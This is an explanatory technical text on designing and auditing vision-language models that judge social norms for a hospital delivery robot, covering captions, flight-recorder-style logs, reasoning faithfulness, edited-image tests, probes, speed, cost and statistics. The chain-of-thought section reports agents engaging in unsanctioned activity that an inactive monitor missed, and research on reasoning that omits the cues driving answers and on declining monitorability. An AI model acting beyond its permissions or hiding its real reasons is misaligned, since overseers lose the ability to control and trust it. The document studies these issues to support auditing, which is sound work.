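Before training their classifier, Cagliyan and colleagues used software to remove the names of classes and broader categories from the captions. Otherwise a caption could include the bird's name, leaving the classifier nothing to work out. Loaded words cause the same problem in norm recognition. "The robot is intruding on two people" already contains the verdict the reasoner is supposed to reach, and words like "interrupting", "loitering" and "private" can also give it away.

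An engineer can search stored captions for such words, replace them with neutral descriptions and rerun the reasoner. For example, the engineer could replace the sentence about intruding with "The robot is one metre from two people who are facing each other." If the verdict changes, the captioner had made part of the judgment. No list of loaded words will be complete, so it also helps to have someone reword the whole caption without changing the facts, and check that the verdict stays the same, as it should.

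Even a neutrally worded caption does not show what in the image led the captioner to write "phone". Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this question in their bird networks using maps of influential pixels, though they caution that the mapping methods may be unreliable. The value for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the value for leg colour did not depend on the leg. A robot's caption would likewise not show that the captioner had mistaken head direction for gaze.

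Training can also make captions less like ordinary language. In *Seeing in Words*, Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained a vision model to produce words from which a simple classifier could identify an image's category. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose from 42.8% with ordinary captions to 67.1% after this training, but the text became hard to read. For a dog, the output was mostly the fragments "span" and "bern". For people in a laboratory, it was a string of words about fish, oysters and aquariums. Penalising improbable text lowered accuracy to 64.0%, while penalising similar words raised it to 68.9%.

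This is an extreme case, because nothing in the training was designed to keep the text readable. RAPID rewards captions that lead the reasoner to right answers, and its penalty for bare solutions helps keep the captions descriptive. But Gou and colleagues suspect that a strong reasoner still encourages short captions, because it can succeed without some of the details. An auditor may need those details. However, RAPID's captions also helped reasoners that had played no part in the training, which is evidence against a private code between two models. A builder can make the same check by giving the captions to a second reasoner and to people.

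### What robot records are for

A person who reads only the text can't tell what it leaves out, so the audit depends on what else the robot stores and for how long.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store dated and timed records of sensor data, movements and decisions, ideally with the reasons for the decisions. Investigators could use it after an accident or a near miss, and developers could use it to find faults. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording could not affect the robot's behaviour. The team notes that a robot which consulted its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule.

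Their draft has optional fields for a camera frame, a text reply, and a decision with its reason. It has no field for a caption, but a manufacturer could put one in the fields the draft leaves open. Since the frame is optional, a robot could follow the draft and still lack the evidence for the first step of the audit.

Storage is another constraint, because the recorder has a fixed capacity and overwrites its oldest records when full. The draft stores pictures as hexadecimal text, which doubles their size, so a 100-kilobyte picture would take about 200 kilobytes, while a 100-word caption takes less than one kilobyte. If someone complains a week after the robot drove through a conversation, the picture may be gone unless the software saved it separately.

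The IEEE 7001 standard covers transparency more generally. It was published in March 2022 and includes care robots in its scope, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, it sets five measurable levels of transparency, from minimally acceptable to stringent, for each group with an interest in a system. The draft version distinguished users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. These groups need different things from a pipeline. A bystander may want one plain sentence about why the robot drove past, while an investigator needs the frame, the caption and the means to rerun the reasoner.

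Privacy, however, is a reason to record captions rather than images. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) listed the privacy of recorder data as a matter for further research, along with what to record and how often. A frame from a hospital corridor can show faces, name badges and computer screens, including those of people not involved in the incident. A caption such as "Two people stand a metre apart, facing each other" reveals much less.

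Captions are not anonymous by default, though. "A woman is crying outside the cancer ward", with a time and place attached, could identify the woman and disclose something private about her. Text is easy to search, so a year of captions could become a log of who met whom. A wrong caption could leave a false statement about a real person on file. A builder can reduce these risks by instructing the captioner to leave out names, health and other personal details that the norm doesn't depend on.

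Blurring faces in stored frames would protect people's privacy, but it would also hide where they were looking, which an auditor of the corridor verdict needs to see. It would be more workable to delete most frames after a short period, keep those from complaints and near misses under restricted access, and retain the captions for longer. The hospital would have to keep all frames long enough for people to complain.

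## Inspecting an end-to-end model: stated reasons, changed images and internal signals

An end-to-end model produces no caption that an engineer can read or edit. To find out why the model sent the robot between two people in conversation, an engineer can read the model's written reasoning, test the model on altered versions of the picture, or measure activity inside the network. The last method requires access to the model's weights, so it is not possible with most leading proprietary models.

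### What written reasoning can hide

An end-to-end model's verdict may not depend on the scene description in its chain of thought. The model might write, "Each person is looking at a phone. They are not talking, so the robot may drive through," even if it had already chosen "drive through" because the gap looked wide.

Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked VLMs which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. Some versions included a written hint, and others a visual cue, such as a thicker box around one object. In models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, the reasoning cited the cue as an influence far more often than in other models, where it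 almost never did. But even in these models, the reasoning mentioned visual cues less often than written ones, and hardly ever the thicker box.

The same team found that models often mentioned using the background to tell water birds from land birds, but never mentioned using a person's gender to judge hair colour. They suspect that models leave out cues that would seem unreasonable to rely on. If so, a robot that waited for people in suits but drove between people in overalls would probably not mention clothes in its reasoning.

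Text-only language models have the same weakness. When every worked example in the prompt listed the right answer first, this pattern rarely appeared in the explanations from the models in the study, even when it changed their answers. A pipeline's reasoner might likewise output "wait" because the caption contains the word "hospital", but give the two people's gaze as the reason.

A model can also mention a cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 pictures of coloured polygons with marks endorsing a wrong answer. The model had answered all 50 correctly without the marks. With them, it chose the endorsed answer in 44 and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those. When the team added a written hint for the same wrong answer, errors rose to 49, but the number in which the model mentioned neither cue fell from 40 to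 6. In 35 of the 49 errors, it mentioned only the written hint.

Prompting the model to list its evidence and any such cues before answering didn't reliably help. On 40 polygon pictures, the model gave 39 wrong answers with or without the prompt. Six of them mentioned no cue without the prompt, while all 39 mentioned one with it. On 65 recoloured photographs, the prompt raised the error rate from 83.1% to 95.4%.

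Models also write that they are checking the image again when they barely do. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about a picture, added a line such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and swapped in a similar picture with a different right answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% when it received the second pictures normally, but 34.1% after the swap. It scored 85.4% when the user asked it in a separate message to look again. The tests used mostly mathematical questions and only open-weight models. Still, a robot's software should request a second look in a new message instead of relying on a line in the reasoning.

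### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

An engineer can check the reasoning's descriptions of the image against the image itself, whether or not they determined the verdict. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) automate this check in *Journey Before Destination*. They separate the steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, then have another VLM check the descriptions. If the robot's model writes that two people are on their phones when they are talking to each other, the error is worth investigating even if the verdict was right.

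Contradictions are another warning sign. Balasubramanian and colleagues found reasoning chains that correctly supported one answer but abruptly ended with the other, most often when a cue pointed to the wrong answer. Unfortunately, these contradictions were less common with visual cues.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. It tests faithfulness by whether the reasoning helps someone predict the model's answers to changed inputs, and monitorability by whether someone reading the reasoning can detect that something influenced the answer. A monitor can catch many faults without a complete account of how the model reached its verdict.

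Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make this case for advanced AI agents. They cite an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents engaged in unsanctioned activity. OpenAI stated that monitoring the agents' reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running. Because reasoning can be unfaithful in different ways, Davies and Bearman also recommend several tests. Planting cues can reveal reasons made up after the fact, altering the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it, and paraphrasing it shows whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

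Monitoring a model through its stated reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In November, Pachocki and colleagues concluded from two imperfect measures that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor this way as they scale (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). These findings mainly concern agents, not robots judging photographs, but they are a reason to retest whenever a robot gets a new model.

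### Changing one thing in the picture

A more direct method is to change one cue, keep everything else the same, and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose the question is "May the robot drive straight ahead?", which still makes sense if a person is removed from the image. The table shows how three imaginary models would respond.

| Picture | Right verdict | Model that uses gaze | Model that reacts to any pair | Model that always waits |
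|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people looking at each other and talking | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Heads lowered to look at phones | Drive through | Drive through | Wait | Wait |
| One person removed | Drive through | Drive through | Drive through | Wait |
| Door behind the pair closed | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

All three models judge the first picture correctly, and each could explain its answer by writing, "They are looking at each other, so the robot should wait." Only the models' answers to the altered pictures show which model uses gaze. In the second picture, the people have lowered their heads and are also holding phones. Another picture, in which they hold phones but look at each other, would separate the effects of these two changes.

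The closed door is a control because it should make no difference here, though it would matter if the robot were about to enter the room. Suppose the model returns "wait" in 90% of runs on the first picture, 40% with the heads lowered and 85% with the door closed. Lowering the heads reduced the rate by 50 points, but closing the door reduced it by 5, so about 45 points is a fairer estimate of the cue's effect. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses a similar subtraction. In its tests on two models, irrelevant edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object in question.

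The published experiment closest to the corridor is about safety on building sites. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) took 355 scenes, pasted the same worker into each, once near an excavator and once far from it, and asked two VLMs whether the worker was in danger of being struck. A third version of each scene had no worker.

| Scenes judged hazardous | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
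|---|---|---|
| Worker near the excavator | 85% | 100% |
| Worker far away | 76% | 100% |
| No worker | 11% | 100% |

Qwen behaved much like the model that reacts to any pair, and InternVL like the one that always waits. Both still responded weakly to distance, though their verdicts did not show it. Zhou also measured the log odds that each model gave to "hazard" over "safe", and the near version scored higher in 79% of pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL. For Qwen, adding a distant worker raised a closely related score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by only 0.62 more. An engineer who can read these scores should compare them too, because a cue can affect the model without changing its verdict.

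### Testing the reason the model gave

The engineer can also use the model's explanation to choose what to change in the image. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, ask a VLM a question and have it explain its answer. A language model picks out the visual features cited in the explanation, and an image editor alters one of them. Software checks that the change is mostly confined to the right area, and the VLM then answers and explains again.

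The answer doesn't always have to change. If the model's stated reason for answering "wait" is the two people's gaze, and the picture is edited so that they look away, "wait" may still be reasonable because one of them is gesturing to the other. But the new explanation must no longer include the gaze. A model passes only if both its answer and its explanation fit the edited picture.

On 300 questions about everyday photographs, driving and spatial relations, the six VLMs' average scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, but it scored only 0.43 on the spatial questions, which were mostly about which way things faced. People agreed with the automatic scoring about as often as they agreed with each other. Newer models may do better. A VLM could also fail because it misread the edited picture, not because its first explanation was unfaithful. A pass shows only that this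 edit revealed no inconsistency.

Edited images are cheap to produce, but good ones are harder to get. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) obtained 4,396 edited images from 5,079 attempts in about 17 hours, for 643 yuan. But when Zhou checked the first 500 pairs of building-site images by eye, only 80 passed, mainly because the worker was too small to identify. For gaze, an engineer may do better to fix a camera in the corridor and ask two colleagues to change only where they look. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with a sitter who moved only his eyes.

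Changing a cue in an image can show that the cue affects the verdict in the scenes tested, which the model's stated reasons cannot show. If the verdict stays the same, however, the test doesn't reveal whether the model missed the cue or detected it and gave it too little weight. Asking the model directly about the cue, such as where the people are looking, or examining the network's internal signals can help to distinguish these two cases.

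### Attention maps and saliency

An attention map shows how much weight the model gave each part of the image, using the weights a_ij described earlier. A map that highlights the two faces may not be a good reason to trust the verdict more. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was right. They tested 3,090 items on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

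The attended areas still mattered, since hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8 points and PaliGemma's by 11. Such a test needs a comparison with patches hidden at random. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this comparison for a model with a component trained to find relevant regions. Hiding the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1.

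An attention map also depends on which attention heads the engineer includes, since each head computes its own weights. In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) found that only 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B reliably tracked the part of the picture the model was describing. When they forced these heads to attend to a chosen panel of a comic strip, the model described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Forcing random heads to do the same did not redirect the model. Averaging a map over all heads could therefore obscure the signal from the useful ones. Some families of VLM showed no comparable set of heads.

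Even a map from the right attention heads shows only where the model attended, not what it extracted there. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases where the model attended to the correct region but described it wrongly. In the corridor, the map could highlight both faces while the model mistook head direction for gaze.

Saliency methods try to measure how much each part of the image contributed to a particular word of the output, such as "wait". *Saliency-R1* (2026) traces these contributions through the written reasoning to the final answer. This is closer to what an engineer inspecting the model needs than a plain attention map, but it is still an estimate. The engineer can test it by separately blurring the highlighted region and an equally large region elsewhere, and comparing how far the probability of "wait" falls in each case.

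### Probes

A probe tests whether the network's internal activity contains a particular fact. To build one for gaze, an engineer would collect matched pictures of people looking at each other and at their phones, run them through the VLM, and record the vector of activations h at some layer. A simple classifier then learns to estimate the probability that the people are looking at each other:

p = σ(w · h + c)

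Here w and c are the learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Both versions of a scene must be in the same set, training or test, so that the probe is tested on scenes that were not in its training data.

Zhou built such probes to detect whether the worker was near the excavator. Their accuracy here is the chance that a random near picture scores higher than a random far one, so guessing would give 50%. The probes reached 82% for Qwen and 91% for InternVL, but the models' own answer scores reached only 68% and 63%. Both models therefore contained more information about distance than they used in their answers. When Zhou used Qwen's probe to correct the model's decisions, the share of far scenes it cleared rose from 36% to 58%, while it still caught near ones at the same rate.

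A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with the cue. Zhou's distance probe for Qwen fell to 52%, almost chance, on unedited photographs, which had several workers, varied viewpoints and labels based on human judgment of the danger zone. A gaze probe trained on two colleagues in one corridor could fail similarly elsewhere. An unsuccessful probe is also inconclusive, because the model may represent the cue in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

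Probes can also warn of errors in general. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, Mann and colleagues' probes predicted very well whether LLaVA's and Qwen2-VL's answers were right. The best signal they found without access to the weights was how often a model gave the same answer when asked ten times. This takes ten times as much computation and misses mistakes that the model repeats every time.

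### Which design exposes which fault

The designs differ in how much work it takes to find a fault once the robot has behaved badly.

| Fault in the corridor | Pipeline | End-to-end model | Easier to find in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cue: the phones go undetected | Compare the caption with the frame | Change the cue, then ask about it directly or use a probe | Pipeline |
| Invented cue: phones that aren't there | Read the false sentence, correct it and rerun | Check the reasoning, which may omit the invention or never have used it | Pipeline |
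| Wrong norm: the model treats the pair as strangers to pass politely | Rerun with an accurate caption | Confirm that the model detected the conversation, then state the norm and rerun | Pipeline, by less |
| Wrong priority: the robot waits although it is carrying blood | Change the cargo in the question | Change the cargo in the question | About equal |

Changed images can also show where a pipeline went wrong. If the engineer lowers the two people's heads in the image and the caption stays the same, the fault is in the captioner or its instructions. If the caption changes correctly but the verdict doesn't, the fault is in the reasoner. The same test on an end-to-end model gives only the final verdict.

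Probes can partly make up for this. Zhou used them to sort Qwen's 263 false alarms by where the first error appeared. In 59% of them, the probes had correctly detected the worker, the excavator and the distance, so the fault seemed to lie in the judgment. Only 8% looked like failures to detect the worker or the excavator. This evidence is firmer than the error labels for EgoNormia, which came from reading chains of thought, but it is still rough because the distance probe was wrong about a quarter of the time.

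When the robot applies a wrong norm, the pipeline's main advantage is that its engineer can set the facts by editing a sentence. Priorities are equally easy to test in both designs because the cargo appears in the question, not the picture. The engineer can replace "blood for an operating theatre" with "clean laundry" and keep the scene the same. The robot should drive through the conversation when carrying blood and wait when carrying laundry. Testing only the blood would prove little, because a model that had missed the conversation would also drive through.

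## Choosing and testing a design for a particular robot

An engineer can narrow the choice by asking, in this order, which cues the robot's norms depend on, how soon the robot needs a verdict, what it can run on board, what it may store, and who will review its mistakes. Cues come first because a fast, small or easily reviewed system is of little use if it misses the fact that decides the verdict. If more than one design remains, the engineer can compare them by testing each on the robot's own scenes.

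### Which cues the norms depend on

The engineer lists the robot's norms and, for each one, the visible facts that would change the verdict. If these facts are few and easy to name, such as a closed door or a "do not enter" sign, a pipeline is suitable because the engineer can instruct the captioner to report each one. If the facts are too varied to list or hard to put into words, an end-to-end model is the better starting point. Combined input makes sense when separate software measures one or two cues better than the VLM does, such as distance from depth camera data.

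Before building anything, the engineer should test whether the VLM can recognize each cue in a few dozen pictures, because any cue it misses will need a detector or a closer picture in either design.

In *Agreeing to Interact in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025) compared the designs on a related decision, whether a robot should start talking to someone. GPT-4o made each decision from one of four inputs: a sentence stating whether the person faced the robot, a one-sentence caption by the small vision-language model Phi-3 Vision, both sentences, or the image. Of the 84 situations, 27 had a clear right answer.

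| Situation and right response | Facing only | Caption | Caption and facing | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants contact: respond | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Person doesn't want contact: hold back | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Person wants contact, robot busy: decline | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Person free to talk: speak | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
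| Person occupied, such as on the phone: wait | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Person occupied, urgent warning: speak | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-4o gave 25 right responses with the image, 23 with the caption and the facing sentence, and 20 with the caption alone. These numbers are too small to rank the designs. When a caption described someone as walking, GPT-4o assumed the person was passing by, although the person was coming towards the robot. Adding the facing sentence corrected this, but GPT-4o then more often offered help when the robot was too busy to give any. With the image, GPT-4o tended to see people as needing help because the prompt described helping as the robot's job.

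### How soon the robot needs a verdict

The time available depends on the robot's speed and on how far away it can read the scene. Suppose the delivery robot travels at one metre per second, gets a usable picture at five metres, and has to start braking 1.5 metres from the two people. It has 3.5 seconds to decide, or seven if it halves its speed. *IntentNav* (2026) reports measured times for a wheeled robot that requested its next decision half a metre before each waypoint. At its average speed of 0.27 metres per second, that left about 1.85 seconds, and a decision took 1.40 seconds.

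A pipeline makes two calls to a model and an end-to-end design makes one, but the pipeline isn't always slower. Sasabuchi and colleagues ran their captioner on a small local machine and sent only text to GPT-4o. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, sent a humanoid robot's camera images to Llama 3.2 11B on a nearby server and limited its answers to 50 tokens. *LocalNav* (2026) reports 475 queries to Gemini 3.1 Pro over the network during robot navigation. In tests without robots, *Latent-Lens* (2026) timed a VLM that wrote a 50-token description for a small language model, and Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, timed a language model that questioned a VLM before answering.

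| Source | Arrangement | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One VLM call | 0.19–0.25 s |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Language model with follow-up questions | 1.05–2.48 s |
| Sasabuchi and colleagues | Small captioner, then GPT-4o | 1–1.5 s |
| Sasabuchi and colleagues | GPT-4o with the image | 3–5 s |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One VLM call | 1.6 s |
| *Latent-Lens* | Description, then answer | 2.1 s |
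| *LocalNav* | One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.9 s on average |

The hardware differs too much to rank the systems by speed, but the amount of text a model writes affects speed more than the number of calls does. Writing text took over 85% of the time in Ahmad and colleagues' system. In Sasabuchi and colleagues' comparison, the single GPT-4o call also had to return a description of the image, so it still included a caption.

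*LocalNav* reports that a Jetson Orin AGX, a computer small enough to fit on a robot, writes roughly 400 tokens in ten seconds. At that rate, an 80-token caption and a 10-token verdict take about 2.3 seconds, plus the time each model needs to read its input. A single call with a 400-token chain of thought takes ten seconds, which is too long for the corridor. A single call that returns only a 10-token verdict takes a quarter of a second to write it. An end-to-end model that answers at once is therefore usually the fastest option, as Endo and Yeung-Levy also found, but one that reasons at length can be the slowest.

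Follow-up questions also take time. Nguyen and colleagues asked the VLM each question five times to check how consistent its answers were, which took 7 to 27 calls per problem. With combined input, the robot has to wait for both the caption and the judgment, unless the captioner has already run.

A late verdict can still be useful if something faster keeps the robot safe. The controller in *LISN* takes about 5 milliseconds per step and keeps running while the VLM works. In a test on recorded data, *G2-Nav* kept about 82% of the VLM's benefit when the answers arrived four seconds late. Those figures concern navigation in general, and a verdict is useless if it arrives after the robot has passed between two people. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026), a large study of robot agents, found that frequent VLM calls stall the robot and recommended leaving routine checks to ordinary code. In the corridor,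 a person detector could run constantly and call the VLM only when two people stand close to the planned path.

### What can run on board, and what it costs

A model that runs on the robot doesn't depend on a network, but a slow onboard computer can cancel that benefit. In *SPAN-Nav* (2026), a navigation model with 8 billion parameters succeeded in 7 of 10 trials when it ran on a remote graphics card and in 2 of 10 when it ran on the robot's Jetson AGX Orin, where slower responses led to more collisions. Newer hardware narrows the gap. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) gives 204 milliseconds per decision on an onboard Jetson Thor and 196 on a remote server, and the timing was steadier on board. Both models output paths, and a model that writes a caption or a chain of thought will take longer.

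A smaller model is faster but may lose abilities needed to recognize norms. Ahmad and colleagues also tried Qwen2-VL-2B, which took less than half as long as Llama in the cloud. It did well at detecting people and following instructions but fell behind on spatial relations and social navigation.

Endo and Yeung-Levy found that very small VLMs did better as trained captioners in a pipeline than as end-to-end models. However, their pipeline also had a reasoner with 8 billion parameters, which may not fit on a robot that can only run a small VLM. The pipeline is more attractive if the robot can caption on board and send the text to a larger reasoner elsewhere. Even captioning is too slow on an old enough computer. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) reports one caption every ten seconds on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017.

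The price of a remote model also depends mostly on how much it writes. *CAPEX* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and reasoning counts as output. With invented but plausible token counts, the costs per verdict would be:

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, short answer | 1,500 | 50 | 1.75 cents |
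| Image, long reasoning | 1,500 | 1,050 | 6.75 cents |
| Caption call, then short answer | 1,500 + 300 | 100 + 50 | 2.55 cents |
| Caption written on board, then short answer | 300 | 50 | 0.55 cents |

At 500 verdicts a day, that comes to about $3 to $34. A reasoner that generates long reasoning would add the same five cents to either pipeline. Keeping old images in the prompt is another avoidable expense. *CLARO* (2026), a system for grasping objects in clutter, cost $0.13 per task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and removing earlier camera frames cut that by more than half without reducing the number of calls.

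### What the robot may store, and who reviews its mistakes

If a hospital forbids images from leaving the building, the robot cannot use a remote end-to-end model or combined input with a remote judge. It may still be allowed to use a pipeline with an on-board captioner, provided the captions leave out personal details. If the robot may not keep images, a pipeline can still keep a record of what its reasoner received, whereas an end-to-end model leaves only its verdict and perhaps a chain of thought. Nobody can check either record against the original scene, so the engineer would have to use staged scenes to find errors.

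A pipeline is also the better choice if nurses or building managers will review mistakes, since they can read a caption and say what is wrong with it. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a two-stage social robot with readable steps, which let non-technical experts help analyse and adapt it. But only 60% of its generated behaviour logs matched human annotations, so reviewers need to see the picture beside the text whenever the rules allow it. Reviewing is a weaker reason to choose a pipeline if the team consists of machine-learning engineers who can stage scenes and access the model's weights, because they can work without captions. Combined input also gives reviewers something to read, but they learn less from correcting it.

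Bystanders may want an explanation immediately. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), a robot with a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, took 6 to 51 seconds to display one. The average was about 20 seconds, by which time the two people in the corridor would probably have left.

### The five-condition test

The remaining candidates need a test on pictures from the robot's own camera, at its own height and at the distance where it has to decide. Several people who use the building should label each scene, and the engineer should write the prompts using other scenes. One model then judges every scene under five conditions. The scores here are invented, for 200 scenes:

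| Condition | What the judging model receives | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | 30% |
| Machine caption | The question and the captioner's text | 55% |
| Human caption | The question and a person's description | 75% |
| Image | The question and the picture | 62% |
| Image plus caption | The question, the picture and the captioner's text | 70% |

As in the audit of a pipeline, the person who writes the human captions should not know which norm is at issue. The judging model, answer options, settings and allowance for reasoning should stay the same in every condition. Otherwise a difference in results could come from the model instead of the input, as in NormLens. Because some conditions include images, the judging model has to be a VLM, even when it receives only text. An engineer who plans to use a different, text-only reasoner in the finished pipeline should also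 test that complete system in a separate comparison.

| Comparison | Gap in points | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Machine caption over question only | 25 | How much the captioner's text helps |
| Human caption over machine caption | 20 | How much a better captioner could add |
| Image over machine caption | 7 | The gain from replacing the caption with the picture |
| Human caption over image | 13 | What the model fails to use in the picture but can use in words |
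| Image plus caption over image | 8 | What the caption adds to the picture |
| Image plus caption over machine caption | 15 | What the picture adds to the caption |

In this example, combined input is the best option the robot could use, because nobody will be there to write human captions. A team that wants a pipeline because it leaves a readable record should work on improving the captioner, which may raise accuracy by up to 20 points. The 25% of scenes that the model gets wrong even with human captions need a different fix, such as stating the hospital's norms in the prompt. Some of these errors may also come from details the human writer left out or labels that people dispute.

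Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, ran a similar test of whether models can judge if a request is safe in a pictured situation. The test had 57 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair shared a picture and differed by one word, such as standing "behind" or "beyond" a railing at a cliff edge. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged both requests correctly in 43 pairs with the picture, 42 with a caption instead, and 23 with neither. It did almost as well with the caption as with the picture, but the caption only had to describe the general situation, because the decisive difference was in the request. With a plain grey picture, it got 17 pairs right, fewer than with no picture, while another model did better with the grey picture than with none. An engineer should therefore run the question-only test without any image.

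### Whether a lead is real

The 7-point lead of the image over the machine caption could be luck. Because the model judged the same scenes both ways, the engineer can sort them by which condition it got right:

| | Right with the caption | Wrong with the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 90 | 34 |
| Wrong with the image | 20 | 56 |

The 146 scenes with the same result in both conditions can't show which input is better. McNemar's test looks only at the other 54. If the two inputs were equally good, each would win about 27 of them. The statistic measures how far the split is from even:

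(34 − 20)² / (34 + 20) = 196 / 54 = 3.63

By the usual standard, a difference is established if equally good inputs would produce a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time. That requires a statistic above 3.84, and the one for the image's lead is slightly lower. A 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about 0 to 14 points. But the result doesn't show that the inputs are equally good. If the image really is 7 points better and the two inputs' results disagree as often as they did here, the engineer would need about 430 scenes for an 80% chance of establishing the lead. The engineer has to fix the number of scenes in advance, because adding scenes until the statistic passes 3.84 makes it much more likely that a chance difference will pass.

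The strength of the evidence depends on how the scenes split between two inputs, as well as on the size of the gap. Combined input beats the image alone by 8 points, or 16 scenes. If combined input is right on 22 scenes that the image alone gets wrong, and wrong on 6 that the image alone gets right, the statistic is 9.14 and the lead is well established. If those counts are 45 and 29, the gap is still 16 scenes, but the statistic is 3.46 and the lead is not well established. Five conditions also allow ten comparisons, and one or two may pass the test by chance, so the engineer should choose the deciding comparison before looking at the scores.

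### Pairs that differ in one small cue

The scenes should include pairs that differ only in one cue that changes the verdict, like the altered pictures used to inspect an end-to-end model. Without such pairs, a model can score well by relying on an easier cue. For example, if every "wait" scene shows two people and every "drive through" scene shows an empty corridor, a model can get them all right by counting people.

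Zhou's building-site images show how large this effect can be. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about 55% of the time when the safe scenes showed a worker standing at a safe distance. It would have been right about 87% of the time if the safe scenes had shown no worker. It judged both pictures correctly in 47 of the 355 pairs (13%), below the 25% expected from random guessing, and called both pictures hazardous in 253 pairs.

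Each pair also needs a question about the cue itself, such as "Are these two people looking at each other?" Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of pictures that differed in one small area. Three models judged an unsafe picture safe a total of 78 times, and in 61 of those cases the model still answered the question about the changed detail correctly. A better camera or captioner would probably not have helped in those 61 cases.

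McNemar's test assumes that cases are independent, but the two scenes in a pair are not. The engineer should therefore count each pair as one case and score it as correct only if both verdicts are correct. The calculation above would then require 200 pairs, which is 400 scenes rather than 200.

### False alarms and missed norms

A robot can raise a false alarm, such as waiting for two people who are on their phones, or miss a norm, such as driving between two people in conversation. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these errors a system tends to make, and models differ a great deal. Zhou's models mostly raised false alarms, while *SafetyPairs* (2025), which tested VLMs on matched safe and unsafe images, found that the most common error by far was calling both images safe. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found differences even on the same 60 pairs of pictures, where InternVL3-8B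 missed 39 hazards and raised 8 false alarms, while Gemma-3-12B missed 15 and raised 22.

Suppose two systems are tested on the same 200 scenes, half of which show conversations. System A raises 30 false alarms and misses 10 norms, while system B raises 10 false alarms and misses 30 norms, so both are 80% accurate. Suppose also that the robot meets 1,000 pairs of people in a month, and only 100 of those pairs are talking.

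| | Needless waits | Conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 270 | 10 |
| System B | 90 | 30 |

System A interrupts 20 fewer conversations but waits 180 more times, or nine extra waits for each interruption avoided. The hospital has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, and the answer may change when the robot is carrying blood.

The engineer can sometimes shift the balance between false alarms and missed norms without changing the design, for example by requiring a higher probability of "wait" before the robot stops. The robot then raises fewer false alarms but misses more norms, so a design can look better just because it makes the robot less cautious. To compare two designs more fairly, the engineer can adjust both to miss the same share of norms and then count their false alarms.
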